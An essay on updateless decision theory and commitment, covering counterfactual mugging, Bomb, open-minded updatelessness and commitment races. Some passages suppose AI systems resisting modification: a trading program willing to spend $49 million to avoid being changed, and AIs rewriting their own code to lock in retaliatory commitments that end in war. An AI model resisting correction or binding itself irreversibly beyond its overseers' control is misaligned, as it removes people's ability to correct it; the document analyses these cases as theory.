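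Suppose the two fates were equally likely beforehand and Omega is right 99% of the time. Being handed the button then makes it 99% likely that humanity flourished if your policy is to press, but only 1% likely if your policy is not to press. An agent that updates separately under each policy therefore presses, as though this would save humanity. But humanity had a 50% chance of surviving under either policy, and pressing can only hurt you. An updateless agent reasons from the 50% and doesn't press.

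This is a good objection to that way of updating, but it doesn't show that everyone who updates chooses wrongly. A causal theorist can update on the button and still decline to press it, because pressing it cannot cause humanity to have survived.

### Four reasons for acting updatelessly

The self-modification argument and the argument from l-zombies are different justifications, and they apply to different cases. An agent might act updatelessly for any of these reasons:

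- It once committed itself to doing, from then on, whatever it would have wanted to commit to at that moment. This covers only facts it didn't yet know, so the agent doesn't press Fallenstein's first button or pay under the blue sky.
- It cares about what happens in worlds that its evidence has ruled out. It then pays whenever it cares enough, and it doesn't matter when it learned how the coin fell.
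- It suspects that it is inside the predictor's simulation, where its choice could still affect what happens in reality.
- It finds every rival theory unacceptable. This reason might cover any case, but it leaves open which prior to use and how many known facts to set aside.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, investigate how far the suspicion of being in a simulation can lead a causal theorist to follow the policy that would have been best in advance. Suppose an agent in Newcomb's problem thinks it is equally likely to be the real chooser or a simulation that the predictor is running to decide whether to fill the box. If it is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the box. If it is real, taking one box costs it $1,000. Taking one box is therefore better by $499,500 on average,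 even for a causal theorist.

They prove that, under certain conditions, the policies a causal theorist can settle on in this way include the one that was best beforehand. All their methods require the prediction to vary continuously with the agent's policy. In some cases where the prediction jumps, no reasonable theory about whether one is a simulation always gives the desired result.

Even when the method works, it may support more than one policy. Suppose the enemy simulates the defender's response to an attack, and attacks only if the simulated defender holds back. If she would retaliate, no real attack will come, so if she sees an attack, she can be sure she is in the simulation. Retaliating there kills nobody and prevents a real attack. If she would hold back, there will be one simulated attack and one real one, and she may think she is equally likely to be in either. On the earlier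 figures, retaliating then gains 100 if she is simulated and loses 900 if she is real, so she holds back. Each policy leads her to beliefs that support it, so the possibility that she is simulated doesn't tell her which policy to have.

### An agent that loses either way

In counterfactual mugging, an agent that refuses to pay at least keeps its $100. *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma* changes the case so that an agent that refuses is harmed whichever way the coin lands. Omega, a perfect predictor, tosses a coin, predicts what you would have done if the coin had landed the other way, and seals the prediction in an envelope. It then tells you how the coin landed, explains the rules and asks you for $1. After you decide, Omega opens the envelope, and if it predicted that you would have refused, it does $1 million of damage to you.

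| Policy | Result after heads | Result after tails |
|---|---|---|
| Pay after either result | −$1 | −$1 |
| Refuse after either result | −$1,000,000 | −$1,000,000 |
| Pay only after heads | −$1,000,001 | $0 |
| Pay only after tails | $0 | −$1,000,001 |

Once you know that the coin landed heads, the $1 can only benefit a version of you that saw tails, and that version doesn't exist. But the same reasoning applies after tails, so if you refuse because of it, you lose $1 million for certain. When one reader insisted that he had no reason to care about a person who did not exist, another pointed out that Omega would correctly predict his refusal and punish him. In an earlier version, Omega asks for $100 and pays you $10,000 if you would also have paid after the other result, so an agent that always pays gains $9,900 whichever way the coin lands.

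The case supports follow-through more strongly than counterfactual mugging does, because nobody has to lose for the sake of a branch that didn't happen. But it doesn't show that updating causes the loss. An evidential theorist who has seen heads still doesn't know what is in the envelope, and her own choice may be evidence about what she would have done after tails. If paying raises the probability of a favourable envelope by more than one in a million, she pays, even though she has updated on the result. A causal theorist refuses, and can defend refusing in the same way that she defends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

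Paying is attractive here because it leaves you better off whichever way the coin lands. Retaliation after a failed threat also lacks this symmetry, since the defender's policy helps her only if the enemy holds back.

### Bomb, and the rights of the later self

The best-known case on the other side is Bomb, from the philosopher Will MacAskill. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (Schmied 2026) uses a slightly altered version. You have to take one of two boxes, Left or Right. If you take Right, you will have to clean up a mess. You can see a bomb in Left, and if you take Left, you will slowly burn to death. Omega put the bomb there because it predicted that you would take Right, and it would have left the box empty if it had predicted Left. Its predictions are wrong once in a trillion trillion (10²⁴) cases.

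Functional decision theory recommends taking Left. A policy of taking Left kills you once in 10²⁴ cases and otherwise does you no harm, while a policy of taking Right almost always requires you to clean up. Left is therefore the better policy unless death is more than about 10²⁴ times as bad as the cleaning. The same break-even calculation applies to standing firm against a blackmailer, but here the predictor is so accurate that the policy is worth following at almost any stakes. If the bomb would destroy the world, the theory would still recommend Left to anyone who considered extinction less than about 10²⁴ times as bad as the cleaning.

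Schmied reports that MacAskill regards the case as a decisive objection and that Schwarz calls the recommendation insane. Defenders of the theory reply that an agent who takes Left will almost certainly never see a bomb. That is a good reason to want to be such an agent, but it doesn't explain why you should take Left when you can already see the bomb.

DiGiovanni gives a general argument for siding with the later self. He draws on the philosopher Brian Hedden's idea of *time-slice rationality*, which treats you at different times as different decision-makers. These selves usually share values but have different evidence, and neither has a privileged point of view. Your later self should do what is best by its own evidence, and has to take your earlier self into account only as it would anyone else it might need to coordinate with.

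On this view, a sure loss over time doesn't prove that anyone chose irrationally, because nobody chose the whole sequence. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, a later study of Eve's problem, considers binding as one possible solution. It similarly concludes that if all the proposed solutions fail, such cases show that an argument from sure losses cannot establish irrationality.

DiGiovanni agrees that your earlier self should bind your later self if it can. But he thinks that forming an intention doesn't bind anyone, just as declaring your support for a social norm doesn't oblige other people to follow it. One objection is that we often get our later selves to do things, such as going to the gym, by intending to do them. He replies that the later self usually has its own reasons, such as wanting to get fit. Someone who sees $1 million in a transparent box, with another $1,000 beside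 it, has no such reason to leave the $1,000. The policy of leaving it "makes more money" only according to the probabilities the person held before seeing the money, and the dispute is about whether those should still count.

DiGiovanni also answers the suggestion that if the hitchhiker would gladly have set up a costly device in the desert to make himself pay in town, he might as well pay without one. He compares this with a case in which your mother, who values your survival as much as you do, meets you and the driver in town. The driver, who is frail and harmless, demands that she burn $5. In the desert, you might have wanted to guarantee that she would do it, but that isn't a reason for her to burn the money now.

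The comparison supports DiGiovanni less well if the driver's decision to pick you up depended on an accurate forecast of what your mother would do. Someone who thinks the hitchhiker should pay may then think that your mother should too. Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, argues that ignoring later observations is a virtue in an agent that needs to give reliable assurances. DiGiovanni can grant that the assurance is useful and still deny that the person who gave it has a reason to keep it.

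He accepts that it may be worth persuading yourself to believe in updatelessness, but he worries that people will then apply it where this justification fails. They may use it in cases like the blue-sky mugging, where no earlier self wanted to bind them. Or they may give up something valuable to honour a commitment that never had any effect, because they could always have gone back on it.

### Loyalty to one's past self

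Schmied tries to keep the recommendations of functional decision theory while giving up the claim that they follow from decision theory. Everyone agrees that if you could make yourself unable to pay a blackmailer who predicts you accurately, you should. You could therefore commit now to doing whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Schmied calls this the *great commitment*, and the study of what it covers *commitment theory*. When the time comes, you follow through to cooperate with your past self, or out of loyalty to it.

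You can then accept that taking Left in Bomb is bad for you on your present evidence, and still take it because you committed yourself. You don't have to claim that your choice changes the past or affects people in other possible worlds. Schmied compares this to telling yourself at night to get up early, which can get you out of bed in the morning even if you don't feel like it. Schmied treats whether anyone could keep the commitment with a bomb in front of them as a question about human psychology.

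Dai objected to conceding that we should force our future selves to be irrational. He wants someone to first rule out the possibility of a single account of rationality that an agent could follow at all times. Schmied answered that rationality could have two parts, one concerned with decisions and the other with commitments. But this leaves open which part should take priority when they conflict, as they do in Bomb. Schmied also thinks the proposal fails, because anyone who defends taking Left as the correct decision has to answer the questions about other possible worlds that the proposal was meant to avoid.

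Another reader was disturbed by the post's invitation to make the great commitment on the spot, and believed it would be very foolish to do so without thinking it through. That seems right if the commitment could require you to die, and even more so if it could require everyone to die.

One comment, written as an alternative ending to Bomb, raises a different problem. The agent sees the bomb and wonders how firmly she made the commitment. Omega knows her better than she knows herself, so it is more likely that she is about to take Right than that Omega has made a mistake. Suppose she had put the chance that her resolve would fail at one in a million. The bomb is almost certain to be there if her resolve is going to fail, but there is only a 1 in 10²⁴ chance of it being there if her resolve is going to hold. Once she sees the bomb, the odds are about 10¹⁸ to 1 that she will take Right.

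An attack gives the defender the same kind of evidence about herself. Suppose she was 90% sure that she would retaliate, and her enemy can tell whether she would. On the earlier figures, the chance of attack is 1% if she would retaliate and 20% if she wouldn't. After an attack, she should be only about 31% sure that she is someone who would retaliate (0.9 × 1% against 0.1 × 20%). The enemy probably attacked because it saw that she had never really committed herself. If so, she has no commitment to be loyal to.

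## What if the beliefs behind the policy were wrong or incomplete?

If an enemy attacks a defender who has committed to retaliate, the defender may have been unlucky or may have misjudged the danger from the start. An updateless agent allows for bad luck when it chooses its policy, so bad luck gives it no reason to reconsider. Bad beliefs are harder to deal with, because the policy is best only according to the prior the agent used to choose it. That prior may be badly calibrated, so that events the agent gives a 1 in 1000 chance happen far more often. It may also leave out a possibility, or the agent may have formed it before thinking the matter through.

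### A chance of 1 in 1000 that should have been 1 in 5

Suppose there are two kinds of enemy. A calculating enemy forecasts perfectly whether the defender would retaliate, and attacks only if she would hold back. A reckless enemy attacks regardless. As before, an unanswered attack is worth −100 and the end of the world −1000. If p is the chance that the enemy is reckless, a policy of retaliating is worth −1000p. A policy of holding back is worth −100, because either kind of enemy will then attack. So retaliating is the better policy if p is below 10%.

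The defender studies her intelligence files, puts p at 1 in 1000 and commits herself to retaliating. Then an attack comes. She rereads the files and finds that their evidence had supported 1 in 5 all along.

| Chance that the enemy is reckless | Retaliate | Hold back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1000, as she believed | −1 | −100 |
| 1 in 5, as her evidence supported | −200 | −100 |

The attack alone proves that this enemy is reckless, since a calculating one would not have attacked. An updateless defender sets that fact aside, just as she would set aside the result of Omega's coin toss, because an attack was always possible. Discovering the mistake about the files is different, because it shows that retaliating was the worse policy even before the attack, given the evidence she had then.

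She may find it hard to tell the two apart, because an attack that she thought very unlikely is evidence that she misjudged the odds. Suppose she was 95% sure of her estimate of 1 in 1,000 and thought there was a 5% chance that the files supported 1 in 5. The chance that her estimate was right and an attack came anyway was 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.00095. The chance that she had misjudged the files and an attack came was 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01. After an attack, she should be about 91% sure that she misjudged the files, even before reopening them.

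### When the act can depend on the finding

A policy can specify what to do if a review of the files turns up a mistake. For example, a defender who thinks there is a 5% chance of a mistake could decide to retaliate unless the review raises that chance to at least 20%. Whether this is a good policy depends on what a calculating enemy can forecast.

If the enemy has its own copy of the files and reads them correctly, it knows what a review would find and forecasts what she would do given that finding. An enemy without the files can forecast only the chance that she would hold back, averaged over everything a review might find. We assume that a calculating enemy without the files attacks with a probability equal to that average chance.

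| Policy | Enemy has the files | Enemy does not have the files |
|---|---|---|
| Retaliate whatever the review finds | −11 | −11 |
| Retaliate unless the review finds 1 in 5 | −6 | −50 |
| Hold back whatever the review finds | −100 | −100 |

The exception is worth having if the enemy has the files. It then invites an attack only in the 5% of cases where the review finds a mistake, and in those cases retaliating would have been worse. If the enemy doesn't have the files, the exception invites an attack in every case, including the 95% in which her estimate was right and she would respond by ending the world. Judged by her beliefs before the review, she should then retaliate even after the review has found 1 in 5.

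In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) make the same point with a version of counterfactual mugging. The payment is now $10 after heads and the reward $100 after tails. Omega's coin has an unknown bias, and the agent watches some practice tosses before the real one. If Omega considers only what the agent would do after seeing those particular tosses, the agent should use them to estimate the bias, and pay unless the estimated chance of heads is above 10/11. If Omega instead averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should pay regardless of what they showed. An updateless agent therefore uses a piece of evidence when the predictor's forecast also takes that evidence into account.

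Some defenders could not usefully have made retaliation depend on the finding. A defender who was certain that p was 1 in 1000 would have expected any later finding of 1 in 5 to be the reviewer's error. She could mention the finding in her policy, but it would not change her estimate or her plan to retaliate. A defender who had never thought of reckless enemies could not have planned for a finding about them.

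### Coins made of mathematics

The defender might have made an arithmetic error. In that case, she already had all the facts and only needed to calculate more carefully. An updateless agent that ignores everything it has learned since forming its prior would also have to ignore the corrected result.

*Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* isolates this problem by replacing Omega's coin with the 10,000th digit of pi. Omega asks for the $100 if the digit is even, and may give the $10,000 reward if it is odd. To someone who has not calculated the digit, odd and even may seem equally likely, and a policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950, as it did with the coin. Once a calculation shows that the digit is even, paying only loses $100. An agent that is updateless about mathematics pays anyway, acting on a probability of one half that it now knows to be false. This is stranger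 than paying after the coin flip, because the coin could have landed the other way, while the digit could never have been odd.

The reason for paying is that someone who writes an algorithm before calculating the digit may want it to pay whatever it later proves about the digit. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* compares this to accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. So it seems that an AI can never revise its probabilities about mathematics if it wants its later choices to match the ones it would make now. It would have to keep paying even when the answer was as obvious as 2 + 2 = 4.

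One reader of *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* objected that the case stops making sense once the agent can check the digit. If the digit is odd, Omega has to work out what the agent would have done after checking and finding it even, but no correct check could show an odd digit to be even. Omega could consider what the agent would do if its check malfunctioned, but then the agent has to doubt its own calculations.

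Suppose instead that Omega simulates the agent making a correct calculation. An agent that can calculate the digit then gains by using the result. If the digit is even, it refuses to pay and keeps its $100. If the digit is odd, the simulated agent discovers this, realises that no real money is at stake, and agrees to pay, so the real agent receives $10,000. At even odds, this policy is worth $5,000, which is $50 more than always paying. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*, a record of 2013 discussions at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, likewise distinguishes a "stupid" agent, which can't compute the result and should pay, from a "smart" agent that can.

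So the agent has to act on a probability it knows to be false only if other people's forecasts depend on what it would do after a false result. Even so, the choice of prior matters a lot, because beliefs formed before much thinking can be very poor. Demski and colleagues describe the early beliefs of such an agent as close to arbitrary, and think it should act as if it had updated whenever that benefits it. They don't yet know how to build an agent that does this, partly because it is unclear what counts as an observation when an agent learns by thinking.

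### Possibilities the agent never considered

An agent assigns no probability to a possibility it has never thought of, so it cannot learn about that possibility by ordinary updating. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) ask what should happen to a commitment when the agent that made it becomes aware of a new possibility.

One example uses the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. Alice's opponent is a predictor that forecasts what she will do and then moves first. Alice gets −1 if she swerves and the predictor doesn't, and −10 if they crash, which are the defender's payoffs divided by 100. She has never imagined a "crazy" predictor that drives straight on whatever she does, so she plans never to swerve, confident that the predictor will foresee this and swerve itself. It occurs to her that the predictor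 might be crazy only after it has driven straight on.

If Alice is *closed-mindedly* updateless, she ignores the new possibility and crashes. If she is *open-mindedly* updateless, she asks what probability she should have given to a crazy predictor at the start, had she thought of it. She then follows the policy that is best under that revised prior, among those consistent with what she has already done. She does not count the predictor's driving straight as evidence. If she decides the probability should have been 1 in 5, never swerving was worth −2, so she swerves. If she decides it should have been 1 in 1000, never swerving was worth −0.01, so she keeps driving straight even though she is certain to crash.

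An open-minded defender would spare the world if she had failed to consider reckless enemies and should have given them a probability above 10%. She would still destroy it if the right probability was lower and she had merely been unlucky.

Others can also exploit open-mindedness. A normal predictor that knows Alice is open-minded can drive straight just to make her think of crazy predictors, and she will swerve. Similarly, a calculating enemy could attack to look reckless. Macé and colleagues consider a version in which Alice refuses to revise her policy whenever being willing to revise it would let somebody exploit her. But then she crashes into crazy predictors even when she thinks swerving is the better policy by her revised prior. No version avoids both faults in every case. They prefer the exploitable version because they think the other puts too much weight on avoiding exploitation.

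A reader of *Open-minded updatelessness* objected that any way of revoking a commitment reduces its value. The reply was that an open-minded agent loses no expected value in the relevant sense when it revokes the commitment after becoming aware of a new kind of opponent. That is right under the revised prior, but the reader has a point under the original one, because an enemy has less to fear from a threat if it can get the threat withdrawn by showing the agent something new.

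The hardest question Macé and colleagues leave open is what the revised prior should be. Under a popular proposal, *reverse Bayesianism*, the agent keeps the relative odds of the possibilities it already knew about. This doesn't determine how much probability the new possibility should get, and critics point out that thinking of it may itself change the odds between the old ones. If Alice divides her probability equally between normal and crazy predictors, she swerves. If she reasons about how predictors might have evolved, she could arrive at almost any figure. A defender who has just thought of reckless enemies likewise has to choose a probability, and whether she ends the world depends on whether it is above or below 10%.

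They also leave open whether an agent should be open-minded about its values, and when it would prefer to become closed-minded. It might choose to become closed-minded if opponents could simulate a fixed policy more easily, or if it feared that later reflection would give it beliefs it now rejects.

### A prior that leaves nothing out

Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) argues that an agent using updateless decision theory (UDT) makes matters worse if it tries to avoid such surprises by starting with a very broad prior that gives some weight to every strange possibility. Suppose the agent's prior makes it equally likely to end up on Earth or in Lizard World, where the lizards admire updating for its own sake and richly reward anyone whose policy is to update. If the lizards offer more than Omega does, the agent will refuse Omega's counterfactual mugging on Earth. It can see that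 it is on Earth, but this doesn't change its calculation.

One reader of *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* replied that a broad prior would also include worlds that punish updating, and these might cancel out the lizards. Demski admitted overstating the problem but doubted that everything would cancel. In many situations, a broad prior would probably still lead the agent to act more on imaginary worlds than on what it knew about its own world.

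In another of Demski's examples, Omega returns every week, asks for another $100 and explains that it is still using the original coin toss. An updateless agent will have paid $10,000 by the hundredth week and will keep paying forever because, judged by its prior, each payment is as good as the first. Many people who would pay once will feel foolish long before the hundredth week, especially if Omega uses a digit of pi instead of a coin.

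Demski considers a requirement called *eventual learning*, under which the agent's prior incorporates its evidence after a delay, so the agent eventually takes account of every fact and stops paying. Such an agent is dynamically inconsistent, and beforehand it would want to bind itself to keep paying. Demski doesn't fully endorse the requirement, but argues that the wish to bind oneself is only as sound as the prior behind it. Anyone who states a decision problem assumes that the prior is accurate, but a real agent has to find out what problem it is in.

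### Bargaining between hypotheses

Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025) uses a numerical example to show how an updateless agent can fail to learn. An AI thinks humans are equally likely to value puppies or rainbows, and it will soon be able to observe which. If they value rainbows, a universe full of rainbows is worth 100. If they value puppies, which are harder to make, a universe full of puppies is worth 90. Making whatever humans turn out to value has an expected utility of 95, while always making rainbows has an expected utility of 50, so here an updateless AI acts on what it observes.

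Suppose people also care about what the AI would have done if their values had been different. If they value rainbows, a policy of always making rainbows is worth 200, because they count the rainbows in both cases. The expected utility of this policy is 100, compared with 95 for making what people value. An updateless AI therefore makes rainbows even after learning that people value puppies.

Demski proposes treating the hypotheses as parties to a bargain. By default, the agent does what an updateful agent would do, and it chooses another policy only if no hypothesis does worse under it. Among the policies that qualify, it picks the one with the largest product of the hypotheses' gains. Here neither hypothesis can gain without the other losing, so the AI makes what people value and accepts 95 instead of 100.

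If the defender chooses her policy by bargaining between two hypotheses, that her enemy is calculating and that it is reckless, she never retaliates. Her fallback is to hold back, which is worth −100 under both. A policy of retaliating is worth 0 if the enemy is calculating but −1000 if it is reckless. Because that is worse than the fallback under the reckless hypothesis, bargaining rules out retaliation even if the odds of a reckless enemy are 1 in 1000. This protects her if her prior is badly calibrated, but she gives up a threat that would nearly always have worked. The result also depends on how she divides up her prior, although Demski suggests weighting the hypotheses by their probability to reduce this dependence.

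A reader objected that if people care equally about both worlds, the AI should make rainbows, because they take fewer resources to make. Demski answered that the aim is to serve people's true values, whichever those are, and that averaging over guesses about them can sacrifice the true ones completely. Demski also admitted that the method fails when people value under one hypothesis exactly what they hate under another. No option can then improve on the fallback under both hypotheses, so the product of gains is always zero and the method can't rank any option above the fallback.

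### Soto's trade-off and Yudkowsky's reply

In 2024 Martín Soto, who had worked with Demski on agents that are updateless about mathematics, argued that the difficulty isn't specific to any one proposal. Letting a later act depend on new information helps an agent respond well, but it also gives other agents a way to influence what it does. In Chicken, a driver who swerves only after seeing that the other driver won't will avoid a crash, but an opponent who knows this will never swerve.

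Soto argues that an agent can't generally benefit from information and avoid exploitation by learning everything and then deciding which information to use. If this decision depends on the information, opponents can exploit it as before, and if it doesn't, the agent gains nothing from having learned anything. An agent can sometimes do both. If it knew that a digit of pi would be useful only for answering a quiz question, it could calculate the digit for the quiz and ignore it everywhere else. But to know in advance which situations it will meet, it has to rely on its prior. Soto concludes that no rule can determine which information an agent should act on without relying on prior beliefs. Waiting for a better prior is also risky if other agents are racing to commit first.

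Yudkowsky objected that updateless agents have no reason to fear information. They respond to it as their past selves would have wanted, so learning something never disrupts their plans unless an opponent punishes them merely for knowing it, and he thought such an opponent would lose by doing so. Soto agreed that updateless agents can learn freely, and said that calling them "scared" had been a caricature. The trade-off is whether to let one's acts depend on what one has learned, and agents with different priors will choose differently. Some will be stuck with bad priors, and some will fail to coordinate with each other.

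The example of the defender's intelligence files supports both of them. As Yudkowsky says, she loses nothing by reading the files, since she can still retaliate if that is the better policy. But whether she should act on what she reads depends on whether the enemy has the files too. If she is wrong about that, she may end the world to uphold a threat that deterred the enemy no better than one with an exception would have. Yudkowsky's argument shows that information cannot harm an updateless agent as judged by its own prior, so it offers little reassurance if that prior is wrong.

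### Trusting a successor that knows more

A defender who doubts her own judgement might leave the decision to someone who will know more at the time, possibly her later self. Demski and colleagues study when an agent would be content to do this. They say that an agent *trusts* a successor if it would not prefer to modify the successor.

Earlier work on this question dealt with agents that act only on what they can prove. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes how such an agent, before handing over to a successor, wants to be sure that whatever the successor proves will be true, but can't establish even that its own proofs are sound. The difficulty comes from Löb's theorem in mathematical logic, and Stuart Armstrong observed that it does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities.

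Demski and colleagues first consider an updateless agent that chooses its whole policy at once. They assume that its results depend only on its outward behaviour, so nobody rewards or punishes it for how it thinks. For any policy in which the agent modifies itself, another policy then produces the same behaviour without the modification, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. They find this unsatisfying because the agent has already worked out everything its successor will do and doesn't need to trust it.

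Their stronger result is about an agent that chooses one act at a time and knows only the rule its successor will follow. This agent also doesn't want to modify its successor, but the proof needs more assumptions. Each modification can change only one response, and the agent's choices must not need to be coordinated with each other. The agent must also value the successor's future choice at least as highly as it would if it already knew that choice. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it, and they consider the assumption a weakness. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* claims to weaken it for agents that learn over time. Demski's *Understanding Trust project update* describes a later paper as an incremental improvement. That paper drops the idea that self-modifications are a special class of acts that always work,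 and gives every act some chance of disrupting the agent's reasoning.

In these results, the successor may have seen and worked out more than its predecessor, but it judges policies by the same prior. A defender who was certain of 1 in 1000 would therefore trust a successor who found 1 in 5 and retaliated anyway. If she had allowed for a 5% chance of error and believed that the enemy had the files, she would trust a successor who found 1 in 5 and held back.

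A defender can trust a successor with a different prior only if she thinks it can judge better than she can what the prior should be. In *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, Demski points out that you can reasonably think someone else's beliefs are more accurate than yours without knowing what they are, for instance because that person has more information. Demski imagines designers who have narrowed the prior they want for an AI to two candidates, one of which would lead to catastrophe as judged by the other. The designers can't tell which is right, but the AI will be able to. They would want it to find out and act on the answer rather than compromise between the two forever. A defender who isn't sure how to weigh the chance of a reckless enemy has the same reason to let her later self decide, as long as she doesn't expect the enemy to exploit that.

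## What happens when several agents bind themselves early?

A defender who commits to retaliation relies on the enemy to learn of her commitment and hold back. But the enemy may have made its own commitment before it learned of hers. Each side's policy may be sensible given what it expected of the other, yet the two policies together can still bring about the outcome both sides most wanted to avoid.

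### Two drivers who won't swerve

The simplest model is Chicken, with Alice facing another driver, Bob, instead of a predictor. The payoffs below, with Alice's listed first, come from *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026).

| | Bob dares | Bob swerves |
|---|---|---|
| Alice dares | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| Alice swerves | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

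If Alice expects Bob to swerve, she should dare, because 5 is better than 3. If she expects him to dare, she should swerve, because 1 is better than −9. Bob is in the same position, so the payoffs don't determine who should give way. In the game's symmetric equilibrium, each dares with probability 1/6. They then crash one time in 36, and each has an expected payoff of about 2.67.

Now suppose Alice throws her steering wheel out the window while Bob is watching. He can no longer change what she does, so he swerves and she gets 5. If he throws out his own wheel at the same moment, neither can respond to the other, and they crash.

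Let c be the probability Alice gives to Bob having already committed without her seeing it. Committing is worth 5(1 − c) − 9c to her. If she looks first, she can swerve if he has committed and play the balanced solution if he hasn't, which is worth c + 2.67(1 − c). Committing is better if c is below about 19%. So if each driver thinks there is a 10% chance that the other has already committed, both commit and crash.

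If a crash would end the world, a loss of 1000 for each of them, Alice should commit only if c is below about 0.2%. Higher stakes make her more careful, but they also make it more certain that an uncommitted Bob will swerve, so she can still be tempted to commit first.

### Committing before thinking

Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that this temptation can lead agents to commit themselves before they know enough to do it well. He focuses on what he calls consequentialists, agents that choose only by the expected consequences of their acts and don't care how their options came about. He describes them as bullies because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, and as cowards because they give in to credible threats unless they have enough reason to worry about their reputation.

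Kokotajlo uses "first" to describe how little an agent knows about the others when it commits, not when it does so by the clock. An agent that works out what the others will do may discover a commitment it then has to submit to, so it can gain by committing before it finds out. Becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once. He thinks agents have strong incentives to do it early, although no real agent can foresee everything it would be committing to.

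In his main example, two AIs think for a while about game theory and then modify themselves to resist and heavily punish bullies. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Years later they meet and are locked into all-out war.

The two standards clash if, for example, two AIs have to divide 100 units of a resource and one of them can use at most 50. The Nash solution picks the division with the largest product of gains, which is 50 each. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each AI the same fraction of the most it could get, which is about 67 for the AI that can use everything and 33 for the other. If the first AI asks for 67 and the second asks for 50, each is asking for what it considers fair and thinks the other is a bully.

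Kokotajlo argues that intelligent agents may make bad commitments even if they see this problem coming. They would all benefit from learning more first, but each of them gains by committing sooner, so they may do it while they are still less wise than we are. Costly fights are fairly rare among people, but this doesn't reassure him much, because people can hardly ever acquire a lifelong commitment at will. An AI could just alter its code, and it might have less to fear from retaliation or a bad reputation. He isn't certain that the problem is serious, but he resolved to be updateless when he first learned of the idea, and is now glad that he couldn't really commit himself to anything.

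DiGiovanni (2026) gives a simpler case in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, a research plan from the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems. Two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource, but each can verify what the other has done only after a delay, so both may lock in the demand before either learns of the other's. Each could promise to withdraw its demand if the two proved incompatible, but an opponent that knew this could exploit the promise by demanding more.

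### Refusing to pay

A threat, like throwing away the steering wheel in a game of chicken, is useful only against someone who responds to it, so a victim can protect itself by committing not to respond. Soares and Fallenstein call their case of the trading program and the virus *counterfactual blackmail*. The blackmailer is a researcher who has read the program's code and demands $100 million. If the program refuses to pay, the virus costs each of them $150 million.

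| Program's policy | What the researcher does | Program's result | Researcher's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Releases the virus | −$100 million | +$100 million |
| Refuse | Does not release it | $0 | $0 |
| Refuse | Releases it by mistake | −$150 million | −$150 million |

Once the virus is out, a causal theorist pays, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus.

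A program that resolved to refuse but would pay once the danger was real would do no better, because the researcher would foresee that too. He is very cautious, but even a risk-neutral researcher should release the virus only if he is more than 60% sure of being paid, since he would gain $100 million if paid and lose $150 million if not.

A causal theorist would still pay a researcher who had copied its code before it could change. It may even resist being made into an agent that refuses, because it believes refusing would cost it $50 million more than paying. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that it could therefore be willing to spend $49 million to avoid the change.

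They also describe a demand that works on evidential theorists without threatening any harm. There is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost the program $150 million. A researcher who knows whether the scandal is real sends a letter asking for $100 million in just two cases: if there is no scandal and he predicts that the program will pay, or if there is a scandal and he predicts that it won't. An evidential theorist who gets the letter pays, because paying is evidence that there is no scandal. But paying doesn't prevent the scandal. A policy of paying has an expected cost of $100.2 million (99.6% of $100 million plus 0.4% of $150 million), compared with $0.6 million for a policy of refusing.

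### When neither side adapts

Refusing works against the blackmailer because he forecasts whether the victim will pay and acts on that forecast. Suppose someone else, without checking whether this victim is likely to pay, builds a machine that demands tribute and ends the world if the victim refuses. The tribute is worth 10, and the end of the world is worth −1000 to each side. The threatener's payoff comes first.

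| | Victim would pay | Victim would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Threaten, and always carry it out | 10, −10 | −1000, −1000 |
| Make no threats | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

When several agents bind themselves early, the situation is much like the game of Chicken. A machine does best to make no threats if its victim is sure to refuse, and the victim does best to give in if the machine is sure to carry out its threats. Each side's firm policy succeeds if the other side adapts to it, but the world ends if neither does.

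The threatener should build the machine only if it is more than about 99% sure that the victim will pay. The victim should adopt a policy of refusing only if there is less than a 1% chance that the threatener will ignore that policy. This assumes that threateners who take the policy into account make demands only of victims who pay. Both sides could therefore be 99.5% sure that the other would adapt, commit themselves, and destroy the world. If the end of the world is worth −1,000,000, each needs to be about 99.999% sure.

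Parfit's two islanders, who died over a coconut, had policies like these. If both sides are updateless, discovering the clash doesn't help, because each chose its policy knowing there was a small chance of meeting such an opponent. In a dispute about fair shares, like the one between the two AIs, both sides may believe they are refusing a threat, so a rule that the threatener should give way because it started the quarrel may not settle the dispute.

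### A procedure that information can't hurt

One response to commitment races is to design a decision procedure under which an agent never does worse because it has learned about the others. Agents are tempted to commit first because others give in to the commitments they discover. If Alice doesn't simply give in, she has no reason to avoid finding out what Bob has done, and he has less reason to commit himself before he understands her.

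In Chicken, she could proceed as follows:

1. She proposes a fair plan, such as tossing a coin to decide who swerves, which is worth 3 to each of them.
2. If Bob agrees, they follow the plan.
3. If she finds that he has committed himself to daring, she dares with just enough probability, r, to make him regret it. He then expects 5(1 − r) − 9r = 5 − 14r, which is less than the plan's 3 if r is more than 1/7.

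If Alice dares 15% of the time, Bob's expected payoff is 2.9 and hers is −0.5. She could get 1 by always swerving, but she accepts the lower payoff so that anyone who understands her procedure will prefer the coin toss.

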